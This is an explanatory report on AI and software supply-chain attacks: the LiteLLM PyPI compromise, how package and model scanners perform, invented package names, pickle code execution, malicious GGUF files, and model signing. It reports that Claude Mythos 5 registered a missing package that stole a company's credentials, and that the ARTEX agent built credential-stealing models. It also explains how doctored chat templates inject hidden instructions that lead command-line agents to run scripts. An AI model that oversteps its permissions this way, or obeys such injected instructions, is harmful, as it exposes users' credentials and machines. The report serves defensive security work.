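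According to InfoQ, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug. He is probably right, since a better-written version would have given McMahon no reason to look. PyPI received 13 reports from users and did not credit an automated scanner with the discovery in its incident report.

### Two and a half hours

Published accounts disagree about how long people could install the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch 46 minutes, and Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* three hours. PyPI, which runs the registry, says it quarantined the project 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, which blocked further installs.

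PyPI's figure is the one to use. PyPI reports that the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload at 10:39, which is 11:58, exactly when McMahon sent his email. The shorter figures cannot be right, because he downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at that time. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 that day to check whether they were affected.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. FutureSearch's count of 46,996 covers only the first 46 minutes. Some downloads would have gone to mirrors and researchers, so neither figure is a count of compromised machines.

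### Who was safe because of pinning

PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were fetching the newest version automatically. Most of the others had some form of pinning. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specifies exact package versions. A project with a lockfile from before the attack was also safe, unless someone regenerated the file during those two and a half hours.

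Many people relied on LiteLLM through other packages. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) allowed the malicious versions, usually because they set a minimum version but no maximum. A lockfile in the developer's own application would have overridden these version ranges.

McMahon's case shows that pinning protects only the installations that use it. His company's project pinned an older version of LiteLLM and was not infected. The editor plug-in installed its packages separately, without pinned versions, and brought the malware onto the same laptop. If the shop pins the packages in its assistant, it also has to pin those in its developers' tools and its build pipeline.

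Pinning an exact version number was enough to keep out 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, because the attackers had to publish them under new numbers. It would not have been enough for trivy-action, where the attackers moved existing version tags. PyPI recommends lockfiles that contain hashes, and notes that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions.

The shop still has to update its pinned packages eventually. PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases so that others have time to find malware. The delay helps only if someone finds the malware, and a package scanner is one way to find it without relying on a visible symptom such as a crashed laptop.

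### What a package scanner looks for

Malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. For example, a build script and a backdoor may both run commands, and a payment library and a password-stealing package may both read a key and contact a server. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, call this the gap between capability and intent. Scanners differ mainly in what they use as evidence of intent.

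**Static rules** search a package's files without running them. For npm packages, an obvious first check is the manifest, which can name scripts to run during installation. Guo and colleagues found such a script in 81.6% of their malicious packages, and cite earlier research in which only 2.2% of npm packages had one. An install script is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a package is malicious. npm has more than 3.57 million packages, so 2.2% is almost 80,000, and most of those will be harmless.

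Better rules track where a program sends sensitive data. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, finds code that reads something sensitive, such as an environment variable, then traces that value through the program and raises an alert if it reaches a network request. A rule could also look for files that launch another program every time Python starts. Few Python packages need such a file, so this rule would have had a good chance of catching LiteLLM 1.82.8.

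**Comparison with the source repository** checks whether the published package matches the public code. The scanner finds the revision for that version, compares the files, and reports any additions or changes. LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 would have failed at the first step, because the project's GitHub repository had no release with either number. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, treats such a mismatch as a warning sign. After the attack, LiteLLM's staff used the same method to check every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6.

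Comparing a package with its source is harder when the package contains compiled or automatically generated files, which differ from the source for legitimate reasons. The comparison also gives less protection when attackers control the repository or build pipeline. In October 2026, LiteLLM's pipeline built and signed a malicious release, according to LiteLLM (2026).

**A sandbox** is an isolated machine in which the scanner installs and runs the package while recording the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Disguising the code does little to help an attacker avoid detection, because the code must still run to do harm. But it may not do anything harmful during the scan. A sandbox that installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 without importing its proxy server would have recorded nothing unusual. The malicious Trivy program installed a backdoor only if it was running outside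 GitHub's build system, and the backdoor then waited five minutes before contacting its server.

**Metadata signals** come from the package's record on the registry, such as its age, recent changes of maintainer, and a name one letter away from a popular package's. Checking them is quick and catches many crude fakes. It would have been little use against the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers published under the real name with the project's own token. The main anomaly was the missing GitHub release.

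**Review by a language model** comes closest to what a human analyst does. The scanner prompts the model to describe what the code does and judge whether that fits the package's stated purpose. A model can recognise suspicious code that no rule describes, but it can also offer an innocent explanation for it, as Claude Code did at first for McMahon.

### How well the detectors work

Guo and colleagues tested 11 npm scanners, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious package versions from research collections and security advisories, and on 7,288 popular, harmless packages. Recall is the share of malicious packages caught. The numbers of false alarms below for GuardDog, SAP, SocketAI and GENIE were calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

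| Tool | Main method | Recall | False alarms among 7,288 harmless packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags sensitive functions | 98.7% | 6,234 (85.5%) |
| Packj, trace mode | Sandbox | 95.5% | 4,656 (63.9%) |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known malware | 93.8% | 108 (1.5%) |
| GuardDog | Static rules that follow data | 89.9% | about 179 (2.5%) |
| SAP (XGBoost) | Machine learning on file statistics | 83.5% | about 314 (4.3%) |
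| GENIE | Strict static rules | 46.1% | about 7 (0.1%) |
| SocketAI | Language model alone | 44.4% | about 52 (0.7%) |

Packj caught nearly all the malicious packages because it flagged nearly every package. GENIE is more selective. One of its rules requires at least three types of system information to flow to the same web request, so that rule misses a program that steals only one or two.

The two language-model tools used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, yet their recall differed by 49 percentage points. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own earlier conclusions, which often led it to withdraw correct ones. It also skips files in packages that contain more than 20. IntelGuard first finds similar cases in a knowledge base built from more than 8,000 threat reports, then gives them to the model for comparison. The result is better evidence about how to set up a review than about language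 models in general, particularly since newer models than GPT-4.1 mini are available.

Recall is probably lower outside the test. The experts who checked the collection used GuardDog and another scanner, OSSGadget, to locate suspicious code, so the collection may favour packages that those tools can detect. If IntelGuard's threat reports describe some of the same packages, its score is also too high. Most of the malicious packages (80.3%) made no attempt to avoid detection. GuardDog's recall was only 7% on packages that assembled instructions while running and then executed them. LiteLLM's start-up file did something similar, although GuardDog uses different rules for Python from those tested here.

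Detectors also become less effective over time. One version of SAP, trained on older malware, caught 87.2% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39.5% of those from 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute this to attackers writing shorter, simpler code that statistically resembles harmless code. Combining tools raised accuracy to 97.2%, from 96.3% for IntelGuard alone, but adding a tool with many false alarms could make the result worse.

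### Few malicious packages among many

The test collection was almost half malware, whereas most packages on a registry are harmless. This changes what an alert means. For illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 new releases are malicious, and that a scanner has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9, or about 100
- Share of alerts that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

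Someone reviewing these alerts would dismiss about ten for each real one. Raising recall to 100% would barely help, since it would add half a true alert. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. IntelGuard would produce about 148 false alerts and 9 true ones from the same releases at the rates Guo and colleagues measured. It would probably do somewhat better in practice, because popular packages tend to set off more false alarms than typical ones.

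Two trials on PyPI suggest the illustration is realistic. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 packages over 37 days, with its false-positive rate set at 0.1%. Each day, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms. In total, it found about 92 malicious packages, or one in every thousand scanned, and slightly more than half of its alerts were correct.

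*MalGuard* (2025) reports a trial of a scanner on 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks. The scanner flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed that 113 of them were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test uploads that used suspicious functions harmlessly, and six were pranks. The trial can't show how much malware the scanner missed, because nobody knows how many of the packages were malicious.

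A shop has an easier job than a registry because it scans far fewer packages. If its assistant receives 40 package updates a month, a 1% false-positive rate means one false alarm every two or three months. The shop can tolerate a more sensitive scanner than PyPI can, and may prefer one. *One Detector Fits All* also describes a trial at a multinational software company that monitored about 1,600 packages. Even with the false-positive rate set at 10%, the company's security team had to check an average of only 1.24 false alarms a day.

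A registry's scanning also comes too late to protect the first people who install a release. When the same group compromised telnyx, trusted reporters triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine, but the malicious versions were still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A scanner in the shop's own pipeline would check even a newly published package before installing it.

### Package names that coding models invent

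When developers ask language models for code, the models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask models thousands of coding questions, note the invented package names and publish malware under one of them. The next developer who follows that recommendation will install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. In the incident that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 exploited a similar gap by registering the package missing from PyPI.

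In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often this happens. In April 2026 he gave each of five models 39,969 Python and JavaScript programming questions, and in November he checked the package names they suggested against PyPI and npm.

| Model | Invented names, as a share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
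| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

In an earlier study, Spracklen and colleagues found an average of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, did no worse than the commercial ones. But the best commercial model was hardly better than GPT-4 Turbo, which had already achieved 3.59%. All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript.

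The first versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. He corrected them mainly because he had counted some correct import statements as invented packages, as a Python package and the module it provides can have different names. The new figures still have limits. The questions had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, and he did not test coding agents that look packages up before recommending them.

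All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the 104 differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160.

Few people seem to be exploiting invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 names he tracked, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. He did not inspect the contents of 22 others. Some of them may also have contained malware, but researchers could have registered some to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. On this evidence, invented names are a real risk, but a much smaller one than the takeover of a popular package like LiteLLM.

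Checking a suggested package's metadata helps more than checking that the package exists, because the attacker's package exists too. A package registered last week by an unknown maintainer, with hardly any users, is a strange choice for a common programming task. The shop could also require a person to approve every package that is not already in its lockfile, including those that a coding agent tries to add.

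### The scanner as a privileged dependency

A package scanner is also third-party software, so each one a team adds to its pipeline is another supplier to trust. LiteLLM's maintainers ran Trivy to make their releases safer, but an attack on Trivy gave attackers the means to publish malware. Scanners often run automatically on every build, in the same environment as the passwords that attackers want.

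Dholakia and Jaff's account suggests that the problem was how the pipeline ran Trivy. A scanner can read packages and report a result without a password for PyPI. LiteLLM's staff responded by planning separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner could not reach the publishing credentials. They also began pinning the pipeline's tools to exact hashes, which would have kept out the altered trivy-action.

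They are also replacing long-lived passwords. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, the build system proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that soon expires. A thief would have to use such a token almost immediately, whereas the attackers could keep LiteLLM's old token until they were ready. These measures make this type of theft much harder, but they did not prevent LiteLLM's second compromise in October.

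Isolation matters even more when a scanner runs the packages it examines. Claude Mythos 5's package stole a security company's credentials when the company's scanner installed it. The shop should run any sandbox on a machine that holds no passwords and delete the sandbox after each scan.

The shop must still place some trust in the scanner, because a compromised one could pass a malicious package as clean and copy any private code the shop gave it. The shop can limit the damage by giving the scanner only the public packages it needs to check, blocking its internet access during the scan, and having a second tool from a different supplier check the most sensitive components, such as the gateway.

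## The case for scanning model files and using safer formats

The scanners described so far check packages from PyPI and npm, so they miss the shop's open-weight model and its LoRA adapter, which come from a model hub. Some files in a model download can run code when an application loads them. The shop can scan these files, or it can refuse them and use the same model in a format that holds only numbers and cannot run code. Refusing them is safer because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it protects only the weights, not the several other files that come with a model.

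### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Python's built-in pickle module saves objects to a file. PyTorch's traditional weights files, which often end in .bin or .pt, use it. A Python object can be of almost any type, including types that a library's author has defined, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object rather than a description of it. The loader follows these instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack.

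For the complex number 3 + 4i, the instructions amount to this:

1. Find the function `complex` in Python's built-in module.
2. Put the numbers 3.0 and 4.0 on the stack.
3. Combine them into a pair.
4. Call the function with that pair and keep the result.

The loader performs the same steps whichever function the file names. Python has functions that run operating-system commands, and an attacker can write a file that names one of them. The command then runs during loading, before anyone asks the model a question, and with the same access as the program that opened the file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on real pickle models that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

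*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorted 15 model formats by whether a file could carry code. Pickle and four similar Python formats were the riskiest. Formats from the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras carried some risk because they can include custom operations or small functions. The paper traces the problem to a conflict between flexibility and security, since a format that can rebuild any object has to be able to call functions.

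### How safetensors stores weights

Hugging Face developed safetensors to store weights without executable code. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a plain-text header, which lists each table of weights with its number type, shape and position in the file. Everything after the header is raw numbers.

Suppose the shop's adapter changes one table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at rank 8, and stores its own numbers in 16 bits each. The header would list two tables:

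| Table | Number type | Shape | Position in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16-bit | 8 × 4,096 | Bytes 0 to 65,536 |
| B | 16-bit | 4,096 × 8 | Bytes 65,536 to 131,072 |

The loader can check this by arithmetic. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so table A needs 8 × 4,096 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, which matches the header. The tables must also follow one another without gaps and end where the file ends, or the loader rejects the file. The header cannot name a function for the loader to call.

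A safetensors loader could still contain a bug that a malformed file exploits. Maintainers could fix that bug, and a dependency scanner could then report the vulnerable versions. Pickle, however, allows files to call functions by design, so no patch can remove the risk without restricting what the format can do.

Many publishers offer their weights in safetensors. If a model exists only as a pickle, the shop can convert it once and deploy the converted copy. Conversion requires opening the pickle, so it should be done on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. Using an outside conversion service would bring back the risk of tampering that OWASP describes. Conversion doesn't change the weights, so any harmful behaviour that someone trained into them will remain.

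### Code that comes with the model

Hugging Face's transformers library includes code for running many model designs. The weights of a new design cannot be used until someone supplies code for it, so the laboratory that invented it can put Python files next to the weights and name them in the model's configuration file. If a developer sets `trust_remote_code=True`, transformers downloads those files and runs them with the same access as the developer's own program. Storing the weights in safetensors does not restrict what these files can do.

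Siddiq and colleagues measured how common custom code is on five model hubs. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) contained it. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, while every repository on two small hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, contained it. An organisation that banned `trust_remote_code` would therefore lose fewer than one in fifty Hugging Face models. The ban would be more disruptive for users of language models, because 64.4% of the Hugging Face models with custom code were for generating text, and new designs are the most likely to need custom code.

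The researchers then traced calls from the files that a library runs first, and kept the 67,009 Python files (out of 128,487) that could run during loading. Bandit, a tool that searches Python for risky code, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. But 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions and which matter little for security. Semgrep, a similar tool with different rules, flagged 4.6%, mostly for rebuilding stored objects unsafely. So a repository could offer its weights in safetensors and still have loading code that opens a pickle. These figures measure careless programming and don't show how many repositories contain malware.

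Siddiq and colleagues also ran four scanners built for malware or model files: ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads. The researchers explain that these tools mainly inspect saved model files and were not designed to analyse the Python code that accompanies them. A clean result from such a scanner is therefore weak evidence that a model requiring `trust_remote_code` is safe.

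Because the loading code is ordinary Python, the shop can check it with a package scanner or have a developer read it. The shop should then pin the exact revision it checked, because the repository's owner could change the code later. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, note that Hugging Face's documentation recommends reviewing the code and pinning the revision, but that nothing enforces either.

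### Chat templates and data after the weights

GGUF is a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, using programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. One file holds the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues listed GGUF among the formats with no known way to inject code. The malicious GGUF files found in November 2026 don't quite contradict this, because their malware did not start when the model loaded. The attackers used two parts of the file that are separate from the weights.

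A model's chat template lays out each conversation for the model. It is written in Jinja, a language with conditions and loops, so it can add a sentence to every request or only to those that contain a certain word. Anyone who can edit the template can give the model instructions that the chat window will not display, without changing the model's weights.

A malicious template can also run code on the computer that processes it, because some Jinja expressions can reach the Python objects behind the template. Transformers blocks this by processing templates in a restricted environment, but servers that use plain Jinja do not, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The restriction does not stop a template from giving the model hidden instructions, because those instructions are just text, which templates are meant to produce.

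The other weak point was the end of the file. A program that reads GGUF uses the header to find each table of weights and ignores anything after the last one. An attacker can therefore append a complete Windows program, and the model will still load and work normally. The appended program cannot start by itself, so a person or other software must extract and run it.

Safetensors' length check would reject the appended program but would not help with the template, because a model in safetensors keeps its template in a separate file. The security firm Spectrum Security gives this warning in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article by 黃 for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. The shop can compare its copy of the template with the original publisher's and treat any unexplained difference as a reason to stop.

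### How model scanners work

Scanners for pickle files usually rely on a deny list. They read the file's instructions without executing them and raise an alert if the file refers to any function or library on a list of dangerous ones. PickleScan and ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, both work roughly like this. The method catches familiar attacks with little computation, but it misses any dangerous function that is not on the list, and Python and its libraries contain a great many functions.

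An allow list permits only functions known to be safe. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting, the default since version 2.6, applies one while loading and refuses any function outside a short list needed to rebuild tables of numbers. For ordinary weights, which need few functions, an allow list is clearly better than a deny list. If an allow list omits a safe function, a harmless model is blocked and the developer sees an error, whereas a deny list that omits a dangerous function lets a malicious model through, probably without anyone noticing.

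Some legitimate models need functions that the restricted loader blocks, and a developer who meets the error may turn the restriction off. Nguyen and colleagues found published code that sets `weights_only=False` while loading a flagged model. The restricted loader also still interprets a file that an attacker may have written, and it can have bugs, such as CVE-2025-32434, the PyTorch flaw mentioned earlier.

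Other tools trace what the instructions would do. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, translates a pickle back into readable Python so an analyst can see which values a function would receive. MalHug, by Zhao and colleagues, goes further by following data through the translated code and looking for suspicious combinations. The values passed to a function are better evidence of what the file's author intended than the function's name, which shows only that the file could do harm.

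Format validation checks whether a file follows the rules of its format, for example whether its tables are the declared size and whether anything comes after them. The open-source tool GGUF Radar does this and also searches chat templates for suspicious instructions. It does not run the model and can write a cleaned copy with the same weights, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian press account of the scan that led to the tool.

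Hugging Face combines several scanners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*, it is meant to check every upload with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. It also inspects the functions that pickle files import and displays results from Protect AI and from JFrog, another security company. By April 2025, Protect AI had run 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories.

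The hub shows its scan results as warnings on a model's web page, but a build pipeline downloads the model by name and never opens that page. Nguyen and colleagues found that the libraries that load models neither block a flagged model nor warn about it. The shop therefore has to run a scanner in its own pipeline or check the hub's results before it approves a model.

Attackers can get past these checks in ways other than using a function missing from a deny list. A scanner and a loader may interpret an unusual file differently, so the scanner approves something other than what the loader runs. A file may contain only a request for code stored elsewhere, which the attacker can change after the scan. Antivirus engines have trouble with malware that keeps changing. Bitdefender, a security company, found attackers using a Hugging Face repository to distribute Android malware, with a new variant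 about every 15 minutes.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2026) showed that carefully disguised pickles could evade current detectors, and JFrog found three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan. Nguyen and colleagues cite both results, which strengthen the case for safetensors because files in that format contain no instructions to disguise.

### Where flagged models end up

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched code on GitHub and other projects on Hugging Face for the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026.

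| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Hugging Face Spaces (hosted applications) | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

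A flag does not mean that somebody planted malware. The most referenced flagged model, with 976 references in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests. The next was a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Protect AI flagged it because opening its pickle file could run code. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of these had moved to safetensors.

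The researchers also analysed how programs load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a hash check or any other test of where the model came from. They found 554 places where a program passed a flagged model to a loader that could trigger the flagged problem, and judged that 553 met the conditions for it. Of the 533 that involved rebuilding stored objects, 272 used a function that offered no safeguard, and 261 omitted or disabled one that was available. In addition, 48 calls to transformers turned on `trust_remote_code`.

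The figure of 553 probably overstates the current danger. The researchers counted a call to PyTorch's loader as unsafe if it did not mention `weights_only`, but since version 2.6 such a call uses the restricted loader by default, so the risk depends on which version each project has installed. A reference in the code also doesn't show that anyone runs it, and Nguyen and colleagues present their numbers as potential exposure. The absence of any hash check is a more solid finding, and it suggests that warnings on the hub have little effect on people who write loading code.

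### A fake privacy filter

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a tool that removes personal information from text. A shop could use such a tool to strip customers' details from its assistant's logs. On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation of Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, called Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to download their repository and run one of two scripts. The Python script first printed fake training output to look like a real loader. A function whose name suggested a checksum test then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser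 passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

The user ran the script directly, so the format of the weights was irrelevant and a scanner limited to pickle files would have missed the script. Examining the whole repository would not have revealed the password-stealing program, because the script downloaded it later. But the fetched command did leave visible evidence in the script, and a package scanner that tracks data flow might have flagged text from the internet going straight to a command line.

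The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The download count therefore doesn't show how many victims there were, and the episode is a good reason not to choose a model by its popularity. A valid signature from OpenAI would have been harder to fake than a place on the trending list. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical loader, all uploaded two weeks earlier.

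### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported on two malicious models that it believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup identifies the agent as ARTEX, a system for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

The first model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, could run malicious code in three ways. Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which ran if the user turned on `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files carried the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of Jinja. PyTorch 2.6 or later would have blocked the pickles by default, and transformers would have blocked the template. An organisation with up-to-date software and `trust_remote_code` turned off would have been safe from all three.

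The code collected passwords and keys from the machine's environment, and any Kubernetes access token. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that let the shop's model server reach Hugging Face would probably have let the stolen data out too. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing these servers to download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

The agent's own machine was the first one the code stole credentials from. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested its model, and the code published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. JFrog learned a lot about the operation because of this mistake.

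Five hours later, the same account published mistral-7b-utterance, which contained malicious Python files but no weights. Hugging Face's scanners had no pickle to inspect and gave no warning. Siddiq and colleagues had described this gap in January, when four scanners reported nothing in the loading code they checked. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, including nine the agent had used for tests. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

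### Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million

Later that month, a researcher named Düzgün reported scanning 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face. He found five malicious ones, from two accounts.

The account Mir2k published two GGUF models with a trojan called ollie stored after the weights in each file. A hidden instruction in the chat template made the models begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, chatting with the models did not infect anyone, because the user still had to run the command. If they did, the trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

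The models became dangerous through an update. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a repost of a Japanese news article, dates their publication to 14 and 16 November and the change to the template to 26 November. It reports that the trojan was in the files from the start, with nothing to run it, whereas 黃 writes that the early versions were clean. Either way, a check of only the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong. An organisation that had pinned that first version would have kept the harmless template, though possibly with an inactive trojan in the same file.

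The other account, timdedid, had published three coding models that contained no hidden program. When a user's message contained certain words, the models' templates added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack targeted AI agents that can use a command line. Users whose agents needed approval for each command would have had a chance to refuse. The researcher could not find out what the script did.

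The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later. These counts may include repeat and automated downloads, and nobody knows how many people ran the command.

### Reading the low count

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 654,000. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among 705,000 (about one in 7,700) and nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets.

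MalHug searched for harmful code in pickle and Keras files and in dataset scripts. The tool released after the November scan looks for programs hidden in GGUF files and for suspicious templates. The two counts probably overlap very little, so the difference between them does not show that Hugging Face became 85 times safer. Neither count includes behaviour hidden in the weights.

A scan also counts only what is online at the time, so it could have missed the fake privacy filter, which Hugging Face had removed in May, and the AI agent's repositories, which Hugging Face disabled on the day they appeared. Some abuse of the hub involves no harmful model file, so even a perfect scanner of model files could miss it. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in late November in which attackers created 3,501 Spaces and at least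 201 model repositories. The Spaces sent visitors through GitHub to a site that tricked them into installing a password stealer.

Nobody has measured how many malicious GGUF files the November scan missed. But even if it found only one in twenty, the true number would be about 100, or one in every 32,700 repositories. The count therefore supports the limited conclusion that this type of attack was rare among public repositories in November 2026.

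The risk per download may be higher than the risk per repository, because people do not choose models at random. Mir2k used names similar to those of eagerly awaited models to attract searches, and the fake privacy filter appeared at the top of a list that many users consult. A developer who downloads an established model from its original publisher is probably much safer than one who searches for an "uncensored" version and takes the first result.

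As with packages, the shop can set rules that would be far too strict for a hub, because it might approve only a dozen models and adapters a year. It could accept only safetensors weights, refuse `trust_remote_code`, and require a chat template identical to the original publisher's. If the contractor's adapter arrived as a pickle file, the shop could send it back and ask for safetensors without first working out whether the pickle was malicious.

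## The case for signing models

To refuse any chat template that differs from the original publisher's, the shop must know what the publisher released. It can't rely on the copy on a model hub, because anyone who can change the template there can probably also change the description beside it. Model signing lets the shop check a model's files against the publisher's own record without trusting the hub.

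In April 2025, Google, HiddenLayer and the chip maker NVIDIA released the first stable version of a model-signing tool through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Google argues that an intruder could tamper with a model every time one team hands it to another. One team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it for a particular task, and a third builds it into an application. These teams may work for three different companies, and they often pass models to each other through a hub. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) adds that nothing on a public hub shows whether an uploaded model matches what its trainers intended.

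One proposal is for trainers to sign a model as soon as they finish it. Other people would then verify the signature when the model reaches a hub, when a developer chooses it for an application, and when another team builds a new model from it. Google says this works only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. If someone has already trained a backdoor into the model, the trainers will sign a model that contains it.

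The shop could use model signing for its open-weight model and its LoRA adapter, but not for the commercial model that answers the hard questions, because it never receives that model's files to hash. It has to rely on the provider to check them.

### How a digital signature works

A signer creates two related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, is simple enough to show with small numbers.

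Suppose that the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. To sign the hash, the signer raises it to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. Anyone can check it with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4

The result, 4, equals the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the verifier rejects the file.

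An attacker who wants a valid signature for 5 needs the private key. In this example they could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to calculate the private key, 7. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a practical amount of time. The OpenSSF tool uses elliptic-curve keys, which rely on a different mathematical problem but serve the same purpose.

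A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this hash, but not who that person is. An attacker can create a new key pair in a second and claim that it belongs to a famous laboratory, so the verifier needs a reliable way to connect a public key to its owner.

### From a folder of files to one signature

A model is usually a folder of files, and an application may depend on all of them. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. The signing program works in four steps:

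1. It computes a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path of each file next to its hash.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, along with what a verifier needs to check them.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the layers of the separate file. The manifest is written as an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds the public key, certificate or log entry that the verifier needs. Because the signature is detached from the model, the model's files do not change, and programs that load them need no modification.

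Signing each file separately would be simpler, but an attacker could then combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole folder as one archive would prevent this, but Red Hat points out that the publisher would then have to sign and distribute many gigabytes again after a small correction. With a manifest, the publisher still signs again, but people who already have the model need only the corrected file and the new signature.

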